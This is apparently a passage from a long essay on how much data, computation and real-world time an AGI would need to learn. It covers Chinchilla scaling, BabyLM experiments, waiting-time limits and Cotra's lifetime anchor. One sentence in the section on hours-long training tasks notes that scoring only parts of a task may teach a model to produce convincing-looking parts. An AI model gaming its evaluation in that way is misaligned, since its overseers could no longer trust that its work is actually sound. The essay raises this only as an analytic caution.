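α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The second term is therefore β/α times the third, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no second term, so it can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which

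B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving this gives the data saving:

**D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)**

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, give a saving of 8.5 times. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the software that fitted these constants had stopped too early. Their corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a saving of 7.1 times. Patel rounds the saving to about 10. The constants A and B cancel out, so the saving is the same for any model that starts from the best split.

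The same algebra gives the saving for a model of any finite size. The last column shows how much the total computation rises when the developer uses the larger model with less data.

| Size of the model | Data saving, original constants | Data saving, corrected constants | Computation, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.7 times | 3.5 times | 2.9 times as much |
| 100 times larger | 6.0 times | 5.3 times | 19 times as much |
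| 1,000 times larger | 7.3 times | 6.3 times | 160 times as much |
| Infinitely large | 8.5 times | 7.1 times | infinite |

The brain may be 15 times larger than the model, and a model that size would need about a quarter of the data. Even an infinitely large model would only cut the requirement from 40 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion, which is still 28,000 times as much language as a person gets. If the formula holds, size explains very little of the gap.

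But the calculation assumes that the formula holds far outside the range of the original experiments. The formula works poorly for models with very little data for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the losses were unexpectedly high. By comparison, a person has about one word for every 750,000 synapses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on how to divide computation between parameters and data, but that advice is for models with about 20 tokens per parameter.

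The calculation also starts from a model that splits its training compute optimally between size and data. Developers often train smaller models on much more data, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the corrected constants imply that an infinitely large model could match its performance with about 33 times less data. That is still about 460 billion tokens, or 2,300 times as many as a person gets.

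Finally, a model and a person with the same loss can differ in ability. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at most tasks. A person who has read 200 million words hasn't reached the loss of a leading model, so we can't use the scaling law to estimate how much data a machine needs to match that person's abilities. The law does show that making current models larger, with the same training method, won't bring their data needs anywhere near human levels.

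Model size may matter more for self-driving cars. Knoche notes that the computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has over a thousand times as many synapses, and Tesla has to make up for the difference with more driving data.

### Experiments with a childhood's worth of text

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, researchers test how much a model can learn from at most 10 million or 100 million words of English. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 10 million words is slightly less than a year of childhood and 100 million is about nine years. This year's competition adds a track with English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

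In September 2026, a model from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carried out the research itself, had the best overall score in the 10-million-word track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other leading entries. The models picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 67% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified where an object was after several moves only 17% to 29% of the time. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored 36% to 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%.

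A year's worth of text is therefore enough for a model to learn some grammar, but almost no physical common sense. Children get much of their physical common sense from sight and touch, so this result supports Knoche's claim that comparing them with models on words alone is unfair. It also fits Patel's view that current methods learn too little from each word. Blind children would be a better test than sighted ones, but nobody seems to have asked them the same questions. According to Knoche, ordering the text from easy to hard, as a child would meet it, has helped BabyLM models very little.

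*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how good a model can get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, which is about Patel's figure for the language in a childhood. With the usual method, repeating the data too often or making the model too large eventually made it worse, because it memorised the text instead of learning general patterns. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

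The researchers fixed this with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a technique that keeps pulling parameters back towards zero. Larger models were then always better, and followed the rule

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. The exponent is three times as large as in the Chinchilla law, so extra parameters help much faster than Patel's constants imply. But there is still a limit. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

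When Kim and colleagues trained several small models separately and averaged their predictions, the group did better than one enormous model, and the estimated limit fell to 3.27. By increasing both the number and the size of the models, they could in theory match the usual method with 5.17 times less data. In a separate test on mathematical text, a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens beat the usual method with 73 billion, which the researchers described as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. A better training method can therefore lower the limit in a scaling law.

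More recent results show larger savings. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving, also from combining models. The models had 18 billion parameters in total, and with 100 million tokens they matched the performance that a standard model needs a billion tokens to reach. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a model with a billion parameters that learned from 40 billion different tokens, 100 to 900 times fewer than the models it was compared with. The model cost $1,500 to train and scored 84.5% on a test of school mathematics problems.

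HRM-Text learned only from questions or instructions paired with responses, not from ordinary web pages. These pairs are much closer to test questions than web pages typically are, and somebody had to produce them first. Better material therefore probably explains part of the reduction in training data. Even 40 billion tokens is 200 times what a person gets, and the model performs comparably only to others with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

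### Saving data can take more time

Most of these methods save data by using more computation. Larger models need more arithmetic for every token. A group of ten models takes ten times as much computation as one, although Kim and colleagues then trained a single small model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the benefit. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 use computation to generate imagined experience, and Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 specialised AI chips. BabyLM encourages the same trade because its standard tracks limit words and repetitions but not computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

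A lower q can therefore mean a lower v, or fewer copies learning at once. Suppose the 100-day run with 40 trillion tokens starts from the best split. According to the table above, a model 100 times larger would need only 7.5 trillion tokens but 19 times as much computation, so training on the same chips would take more than five years. The developer could avoid the delay by buying 19 times as many chips, if the work divides well among them. Each copy would also write about ten times more slowly after training, as explained earlier.

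This is a bad trade when the text already exists, which helps explain why AI companies have put little effort into using less of it. Knoche notes that repeating a dataset up to four times works almost as well as using the same amount of new text, but new text has usually been cheaper. That is changing because the computation used for training grows fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3%, according to estimates cited by Kim and colleagues. The trade also makes sense when experience is slow or expensive to collect, as it is for robots.

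Some improvements don't require more computation. Knoche describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a language model on patterns generated by simple rules before showing it any text. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model trained from scratch. It also did better than a model that had started with ten times as much web text. HRM-Text also reports reducing computation by a factor of 96 to 432.

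The brain may be the most important exception. Gwern considers it increasingly plausible that people learn with less total computation, as well as less data, than today's models. But Gwern doubts that the brain has a much better learning rule, because attempts to copy its rules have never clearly beaten the standard method. Gwern instead proposes training extremely large models for relatively few steps on small, varied and carefully chosen datasets, changing the parameters by unusually large amounts at each step. Such a model would do badly until near the end of training, then suddenly start to generalise as people do. The proposal is speculative, though Kim and colleagues' success with much stronger weight decay slightly supports it.

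Byrnes expects researchers to discover a quite different algorithm that needs far less of both. In the discussion under Knoche's post, Byrnes proposed a fairer version of the driving comparison, in which a machine gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. No known general learning algorithm would become a competent driver this way. If one existed, Byrnes argued, companies would already be using it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

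Knoche agreed that some ideas are still missing, but thought a suitable model would also be too big for the computer in a car. Knoche gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few familiar improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times the teenager's 20, but only about a ninth of the time a teenager has been alive. The machine would start with no other experience.

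## The parts of learning that must wait for the world

Some lessons take the same time however fast the learner thinks, because the learner has to wait for a seed to sprout or for a patient to recover. Suppose a fraction w of a person's 20-year education consists of lessons like these, and a machine gets through everything else s times as fast. Amdahl's law then puts the total speed-up at

**1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)**

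which never exceeds 1/w, however large s becomes. If a tenth of the education needs real time, the speed-up stays below ten and the machine needs at least two years.

| Share that needs real time, w | s = 10 | s = 100 | s = 10,000 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| A tenth | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| A hundredth | 2.2 years | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
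| A thousandth | 2 years | 80 days | 8 days | 7 days |

If w is a tenth, raising s from 100 to 10,000 saves only about two months. A modest amount of waiting is therefore the simplest reason to expect an AGI to take years to learn, rather than decades or days. For Byrnes's guess of a couple of weeks to be right, w must be below about 1/500, even if the machine does everything else instantly.

The table assumes that the machine needs as much real-time experience as a person and gets it all in sequence. A machine that learns less from each hour of practice would wait longer, while one that practises in many places at once might wait much less.

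### Hawkins's case for years of practice

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, now studies the brain. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he accepts that machines could run a million times faster than a brain but denies that they could acquire knowledge a million times faster. He thinks most learning has to wait for the physical world, because intelligence requires a model of the world and, with few exceptions, a learner can improve that model only through physical interaction.

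Astronomers, for example, learned about planets around other stars by building a new type of telescope and collecting data for several years. A helicopter pilot has to practise to learn how small movements of the controls change the flight. Someone who runs a chip factory needs years to learn the subtle ways production goes wrong, and can't learn them from a book.

Hawkins gives no figure for w, but imagines a school for robots that will do construction work on Mars. Training them might take years, and engineers could then copy what one robot had learned into a dozen others.

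The telescope example is weak evidence about education. Astronomers had to wait for the observations, which a machine can now read in seconds. Waiting for new observations would limit how fast a superhuman machine could make discoveries, but a 20-year education consists almost entirely of things that somebody already knows. The chip factory is a better example because its experts know much that they have never written down. If a change in the factory takes three months to show its effect, learning from 40 such changes in a row takes ten years.

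Hawkins also concedes that a machine could learn mathematics much faster than a person, and that a helicopter simulator could in theory run faster than a real helicopter, though practice in it would still take time. In *Jeff Hawkins*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he adds that the learner's body can be virtual. A system could explore the internet by following links, much as a finger explores a cup. Computers can follow links very quickly, so there is no particular reason for a machine that needs only this kind of body to learn slowly.

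*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) argues that AGI can't emerge from language alone. One of its examples is judging whether a banana is ripe enough to eat. Any explanation of that judgment ultimately depends on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without harm. Another example is planning a robot's route, which depends on whether the floor can bear the robot's weight.

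But their definition of embodiment also includes virtual environments, and they don't estimate how long the learning would take. They expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced that a system is AGI until it has controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled situations for an extended period. That test must run in real time, but it would delay people's recognition of AGI rather than its creation.

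### Practising in simulation

Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual environments to supply most of the experience, and a computer can speed up all of them. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he leaves a little real-world practice for the very end and points out that people adapt very quickly in the other direction, learning to get around in virtual reality after a lifetime in the real world.

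The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because designers build virtual worlds to suit human eyes and habits, and leave out most of the real world's complications. A machine trained in simulation would have to move from the simpler world to the more complicated one.

Robots have moved from simulation to the real world with mixed success. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics chip. The simulated robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in 20 minutes. The researchers then used the resulting program to make a real robot walk.

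Hands are harder. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a network in simulation to turn the faces of the cube, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The simulation kept changing details such as the cube's size and friction, so that the real cube would be one more variation. After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand solved a moderately scrambled cube 60% of the time and the hardest scrambles 20%.

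Both projects are several years old, so they set a lower bound on what simulation can teach. They support Byrnes's view that skills can transfer with little or no real practice. But the transfer worked better for walking than for handling a plastic cube, and cooking or folding clothes would presumably be even harder to simulate.

Developers can also collect real experience in parallel. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the 200 million miles Waymo's cars have driven would take one car ten million hours, or about 1,100 years of continuous driving. A thousand cars could cover the distance in 14 months, and the same model could learn from all of them. So w includes only real-time experience that has to come in sequence.

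A rough calculation suggests how long the final practice might take. Suppose an adult has a hundred physical skills as demanding as driving, and a machine trained in simulation needs 20 hours of real practice for each, as a teenager does to learn to drive. One robot practicing around the clock would need 2,000 hours, or 83 days. A hundred robots would need less than a day, if one model could hold everything they learned. Even if each skill took 1,000 hours, the hundred robots would finish in about six weeks.

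Current robots need far more practice than this, and some skills depend on others. But once a machine can learn physical skills about as efficiently as a person, physical practice alone probably won't take years. If a machine can't learn that efficiently, its developers' main problem is the learning algorithm, and waiting for it to practice is a minor one.

### Conversations, patients and late results

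A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people would spend nearly all of a conversation waiting for replies. It could hold a million conversations at once, or practise with another language model that answers at machine speed, but neither would teach it much about how a working relationship changes over a year. Language models also have their own quirks, and a machine that practised with them might learn to handle those quirks instead of learning to handle people.

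Medicine looks like a clearer case of learning that takes years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then four years of residency, which is supervised work in a hospital. If a doctor's education takes about 30 years from birth, residency makes up 13% of it, slightly more than the tenth in the example above.

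But residents see their patients mostly one after another, while a machine could follow thousands at once. The minimum time it needs to learn would depend on how long the slowest relevant illness lasts and how many times it has to change its approach and watch the result. Three rounds of a six-month treatment take 18 months, whether the machine has ten patients or ten thousand. Records of past patients could replace some of those rounds, although they show only the treatments that doctors tried.

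Experiments raise the same problem. A chemist can run a hundred reactions at once, but if each round takes a week and its results determine the next round, 50 rounds take almost a year.

Some results take much longer to appear, such as whether a company's strategy worked. In Cotra's forecasting model, long delays between action and feedback increase the computation needed for training. But slow feedback can't account for much of a 20-year-old's competence, because a 20-year-old has had time for at most 20 year-long projects in a row, and usually far fewer. People learn most lessons of this kind from other people's experience. Engineers, for example, study bridges that have already fallen down instead of waiting 50 years to see what happens to their own. Long delays probably matter more for an experienced executive's judgement than for a young adult's general competence.

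### Training on tasks that take hours

Computer work can involve waiting too. Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or person scores the attempt, and an update makes successful behaviour more likely. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel expected progress to slow as tasks got longer, because a model learning to use a computer might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job correctly.

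Suppose training takes 1,000 updates, and each has to wait for attempts by the latest version of the model. Training then takes at least 83 days if each attempt lasts two hours, and at least 19 years if each lasts a week. Running more attempts in parallel makes each update more reliable but doesn't shorten the wait. Developers can stagger the attempts to update more often, but the model then learns from the behaviour of older versions of itself.

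Mowshowitz replied that developers can break nearly all computer tasks into short parts and check each one. Patel's example was preparing a small company's taxes, which involves finding receipts, asking people for invoices and filling in forms. A developer could train a model on each of those parts separately. If each part takes ten minutes, 1,000 updates take a week. Mowshowitz added that people, too, rarely work for hours before anyone can check what they've done.

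This seems right for taxes but less so for a business plan, which can fail even if every paragraph looks sensible. A developer who scores only the parts may train a model to produce convincing parts.

Faster chips also help, because the model spends much of the two hours generating text. In Cerebras's tests of professional tasks, about 12% of the time apparently went to other things. If the same share applied here, generating text instantly would cut a two-hour task to 14 minutes and the 1,000 updates to ten days. Faster chips don't shorten the wait for a supplier's invoice, but during training a program can stand in for the supplier and reply at once. For most office work, the delays seem more likely to add weeks or months than decades.

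### Mathematics involves very little waiting

A computer can check a formal proof without anyone running an experiment or asking a customer, which lets AI work extremely fast. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 agents, or copies of a model that work on their own, found it in 88 hours. That is about 100 years of agent time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

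The same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, but translating it into a form that a computer could check was a huge job. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of agents wrote the computer-checked version in 11 days, supervised by one researcher.

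These results show how much a large group of agents can do, and how fast, when it hardly ever has to wait for the outside world. The models had already learned their mathematics in training, so the 88 hours and the 11 days don't measure how fast AI can learn, and we can't estimate T from them.

In an interview with Sima, *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, Hawkins said that ChatGPT would "forever be limited" unless it could move and interact with the world. This is one of his stronger claims, and the evidence now counts against it, because software agents without bodies have solved a problem that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Hawkins may still be right about running a chip factory, but the lack of a body clearly does not rule out research mathematics.

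Learning should also be faster when answers can be checked quickly. A model can attempt a proof, find out whether it works and try again, all at machine speed. A system that uses the same learning algorithm for everything might therefore master mathematics in days but still need months to become a good nurse.

### Learning on the job

A new employee keeps learning on the job, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release. It retains a user's corrections only in its context window or in notes that the software gives back to it later. The ability to keep learning after release is called continual learning, and Patel argued in the June 2025 essay that its absence would delay AGI.

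Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to build podcast tools with language models, and rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying up transcripts. When Patel co-wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad. It started to make good suggestions after Patel's rewrites, but this improvement was lost when the session ended.

Patel compared the situation to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next. No student will learn to play by reading the instructions, however good they become. Summaries of earlier sessions have the same weakness. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code often undid an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

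Patel therefore thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had similar doubts. According to Willison's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said in October 2025 that agents could not yet do the work of an employee or intern, and that getting there would probably take a decade.

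Mowshowitz thought Patel could solve much of the problem with existing tools. A user could give the model edited examples at the start of every session, and a programmer could explain each improvement in a code comment. Companies also spend years training some employees before profiting from them, but hardly anyone has invested that much in teaching an AI one job.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, thought reinforcement learning could work much like the way people learn on the job, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regarded these as differences of degree. He also thought that for most useful tasks, something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was holding AI back.

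Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected gradual progress, with developers retraining their models on new experience every week, then every day, and later finding a more elegant method. He gave even odds of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suspected that the limitation would last until somebody found a trick to remove it.

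These replies make it doubtful that AGI requires a perfect solution to continual learning, though none of them shows that continual learning is easy. Even daily retraining would put each day's experience into the model's parameters. If the model needed 180 of these updates in a row, learning a job would take six months, about as long as Patel would give a new video editor.

Patel also expected continual learning to have dramatic effects once it worked. If copies in different jobs pooled what they learned, as in Steinhardt's forecast, the AI might soon become superintelligent without better algorithms. Greenblatt agreed this was possible, but noted that it would happen more slowly if efficient learning took a lot of computation.

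AI companies were putting many separate skills into their models before release, and *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this would be pointless if a human-like learner were about to arrive (Patel, 2025). Patel saw this as evidence that continual learning was not close. The argument is suggestive, but a company might do the same just because it needs a product to sell in the meantime.

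Patel has since become much more optimistic about the pace of AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. That progress supports Kokotajlo's idea that AI could help to invent continual learning, although experiments in AI research take longer than checking a proof. It is weaker evidence about jobs in which feedback comes from customers.

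Even a model that can learn on the job will have to wait to learn some things. An AI video editor needs to learn what its employer likes and how the employer's audience reacts, and copies of the model working elsewhere can't learn this for it. If the audience takes a week to react to each video, 20 rounds of trial and error take nearly five months. But this delay comes after the AI is capable of learning the job, so it would slow the spread of AGI through the economy without postponing its arrival.

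## The human lifetime as a yardstick for training compute

Many AGI forecasters first estimate how much computation training will take, then when someone will be able to afford it. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) considers six ways to make the first estimate for "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. One of them, the "lifetime anchor", uses the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood. It gave by far the lowest figure of the six, and Cotra thought it had only a 5% chance of being the right one. Her critics disagree about whether 5% was too low and whether the brain is a useful guide at all.

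### From synapses to dollars

The calculation starts with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes his method, which counts the signals that cross synapses. If a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, which puts the brain between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, with a central estimate of 10¹⁵.

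Cotra multiplied this by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as a rough figure for how long an intelligent person takes to reach peak productivity:

**10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP**

Because Carlsmith's range is so wide, the true figure could be anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶. Cotra multiplied the central figure of about 10²⁴ by about 1,000, because she expected the methods of 2020 to be worse than the brain's, and got 10²⁷. She then lowered the probability she gave to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because none had trained such a system, and this raised her median to 10²⁸.

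At her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, 10²⁴ FLOP cost $10 million in 2020 and 10²⁸ cost $100 billion. To turn costs into dates, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* (2022) summarises:

- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years.
- Better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that it halves every three and a half years.
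- Companies spend more. From 2025, the budget for the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

Cheaper chips and better algorithms together cut the price of the run about tenfold every five years. It would therefore cost $1 billion by around 2030, which a large company could afford. Her median date for all six anchors combined was 2052.

### Training time drops out

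A childhood measured in subjective years takes the same amount of computation however fast the machine runs. One H100, which roughly matches Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, would take 32 years at full capacity to do 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand H100s would take 12 days. At a fixed price per FLOP, both runs cost the same, so Cotra's model gives the same date for both.

The model therefore leaves out how long an AGI takes to learn. Its factor of 1,000 allows for a fairly large q in the formula for T, but the model doesn't include v, p or W. If a brain-like system could learn only at human speed, and only as a single copy, the model's date would be wrong by decades. Byrnes's estimate of 140 days for a run of this size suggests that the omission is harmless, provided the algorithm runs well in parallel.

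### Why her other estimates are so much higher

Three of the other anchors assume an ordinary neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra estimates its training computation with the formula

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the network does per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. The network needs K × P^α examples, where K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. H is about a second for a network that predicts the next word, because it gets feedback almost immediately, but could be years for one that learns to run a company.

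With her central values, F = 10¹⁶ and P = 3 × 10¹⁴, the network needs about 650 trillion examples. Training takes 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP if each example takes one second and 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP if each takes a year. Her published medians differ somewhat because she used a range of values for each quantity.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A childhood, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
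| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after anything from days to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

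The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough.

The formula also shows why the neural network estimates are so far above the lifetime anchor. Even at one second per example, 650 trillion examples are 650,000 times the experience in Cotra's billion-second childhood. This ratio is the factor q, and it falls within the range Patel gives when comparing language models with people.

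Long horizons raise the estimate much further. Cotra thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could design such a learning method by hand, so training would have to find it, much as evolution did. In evolution, it took roughly a generation to test whether one brain learned better than another, which suggests that H would be months or years.

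She called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and gave several reasons it might be shorter. A parent can praise a child for doing homework without waiting to see how the child's career turns out. OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned to win games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only two minutes, mainly because it was so good at fast fighting that its mediocre strategy didn't matter.

A model could also learn most of what it needs from quick feedback and only a little from slow feedback. Suppose a fixed share of the training examples take one second each, the same share of the remainder take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The training computation therefore differs by a factor of about 150,000, and nobody knew which share was closer to the truth.

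Long horizons also make training time a problem again. If each of the 1,000 updates in the earlier example had to wait for an attempt lasting a subjective year, training would take 1,000 years at human speed. At 89 times human speed, the fastest shown earlier for a leading model, it would still take 11 years. Cotra wrote in a footnote that the model would have to make thousands of forward passes per second to keep the wait reasonable. She imagined a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel in a few hours of real time. That is nearly 9,000 times human speed, so her highest neural network estimate assumes a v far higher than that of any service compared earlier.

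### Why Cotra gave the childhood only 5%

Cotra chose the factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", but she had reasons for a large number. Existing models already needed far more experience than a person. By her count, GPT-3 was trained for the equivalent of 100 human lifetimes and the Dota 2 program for 200. She put AlphaStar at 10,000 lifetimes, though the 13,300 years calculated earlier come to only about 400. Using too large a model also increases training compute, because larger models need both more computation per second and more seconds of training.

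She also pointed out that human technology typically costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as its natural counterparts, and training a model seemed to her more like making something than running it. Finally, babies may be born with some understanding of faces, objects and grammar that a machine would have to acquire.

Even with this adjustment, she doubted the result, because a brain-sized neural network that followed existing trends would need vastly more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The lifetime anchor could be right only if a network much smaller than a brain were enough, or if researchers found a way to train a large one on far less data within a few years, and she thought both unlikely.

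The low figure also implied that somebody should have succeeded already. If it was right, there was a substantial chance that less computation than AlphaStar used, about 10²³ FLOP, would have been enough, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion, which several companies had, would have paid for it. The figure also implied that AI might go from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the economy to adding hundreds of trillions, with little in between. About 30% of the probability in her lifetime estimate was on amounts of computation that she ruled out for reasons like these.

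### An algorithm nobody has discovered

In the 2021 essay, Byrnes replies on the assumption that AGI will use an undiscovered learning algorithm quite different from today's neural networks. If so, it isn't surprising that rich companies hadn't trained AGI by 2020, because nobody knew which algorithm to run. The data needs of neural networks are also irrelevant, since an algorithm that works like the brain's should need about as much experience as a brain does.

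Byrnes also argued that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's conversion of synapses into chip operations already includes any disadvantage of chips compared with brains. As an example, Byrnes used his estimate that a simulated brain would need 200 kilowatts, which already allows for hardware 10,000 times less efficient than a real brain. It would make no sense to multiply that by another 1,000, to 200 megawatts, on the grounds that human technology is generally 1,000 times less efficient than nature.

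This seems right about the comparison with natural counterparts, but Cotra's other reasons don't involve hardware. If the algorithm learns less from each hour of experience than a brain does, it needs more hours, and Carlsmith's conversion doesn't include those extra hours. Byrnes avoids this problem only by assuming that researchers have found the brain's own algorithm. Even then, a machine without a baby's innate knowledge might need extra training. Byrnes chose not to answer all of Cotra's reasons, because some would have required a long detour into neuroscience.

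His own best guess was that the factor should be far below 1 once engineers had spent a few years on the software. Simulating neurons is a wasteful way to run an algorithm that somebody understands, as in the earlier example of the sine wave. Byrnes later added an example from video games to the 2023 essay. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach normal speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. But rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

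The example supports a large saving for a machine that people understand completely. The size of the saving for a brain is harder to estimate. Carlsmith's allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP per signal leaves out most of what happens inside a neuron, so the estimate may already include part of the saving.

### Does the brain's computation matter at all?

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in 2021. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that forecasters find a comparison based on computation more convincing only because they understand computation less well than energy.

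Yudkowsky also pointed to a failed forecast from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain does ten trillion operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach this level, and with it human-level AI, around 2010. Supercomputers got there in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky thinks that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation a given level of knowledge requires, and that only the first of these can be read off a graph.

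Yudkowsky was still confident that somebody who knew how could build a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses. On that view, the brain's computation is a rough upper limit on what a good enough design would need, which is close to how Byrnes uses it. Neither view implies when anybody will have the design. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies more strongly to using the lifetime anchor to predict when AGI will arrive than to using it to estimate how much computation AGI will eventually need.

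Kokotajlo also defended the lifetime figure as a guide to dates. He drew an analogy with the aeroplane, saying that someone could have made a decent forecast of its invention by comparing the power and weight of engines with those of birds, without understanding how birds stay up for so long. In a discussion soon after Cotra's report, another researcher replied that the measured scaling laws of neural networks were a much better guide than the human lifetime. Kokotajlo answered that those laws show how to use a given amount of compute efficiently, but not how much training a model needs before it becomes useful. He said a brain-sized network might be useful long before it had trained on the recommended amount of data.

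Kokotajlo also doubted that training needed long horizons. GPT-3 had learned a great deal just by predicting the next word, and the brain seems to adjust itself constantly, without waiting years for feedback. The other researcher objected that the horizon depends on the task, not on how often the learner updates. But both agreed that a model could train mostly on quick feedback and then a little on longer tasks, which would keep the average horizon short. Companies now train language models roughly this way, so Kokotajlo was probably right to put more weight on short horizons.

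Even with all the weight on short horizons, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a median of 2031 and the other researcher's gave 2041, because the two versions also differed in other numbers. Yudkowsky later asked what use the model was if people could get 2030 or 2050 from it depending on their inputs. Kokotajlo replied that working through the numbers had changed his intuitions, not the other way round.

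### Raising an AGI on a gaming PC

In the 2023 essay, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from that year, with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, could run, at human speed, an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. This assumes that researchers have had about three years to improve the algorithm after learning how to build AGI.

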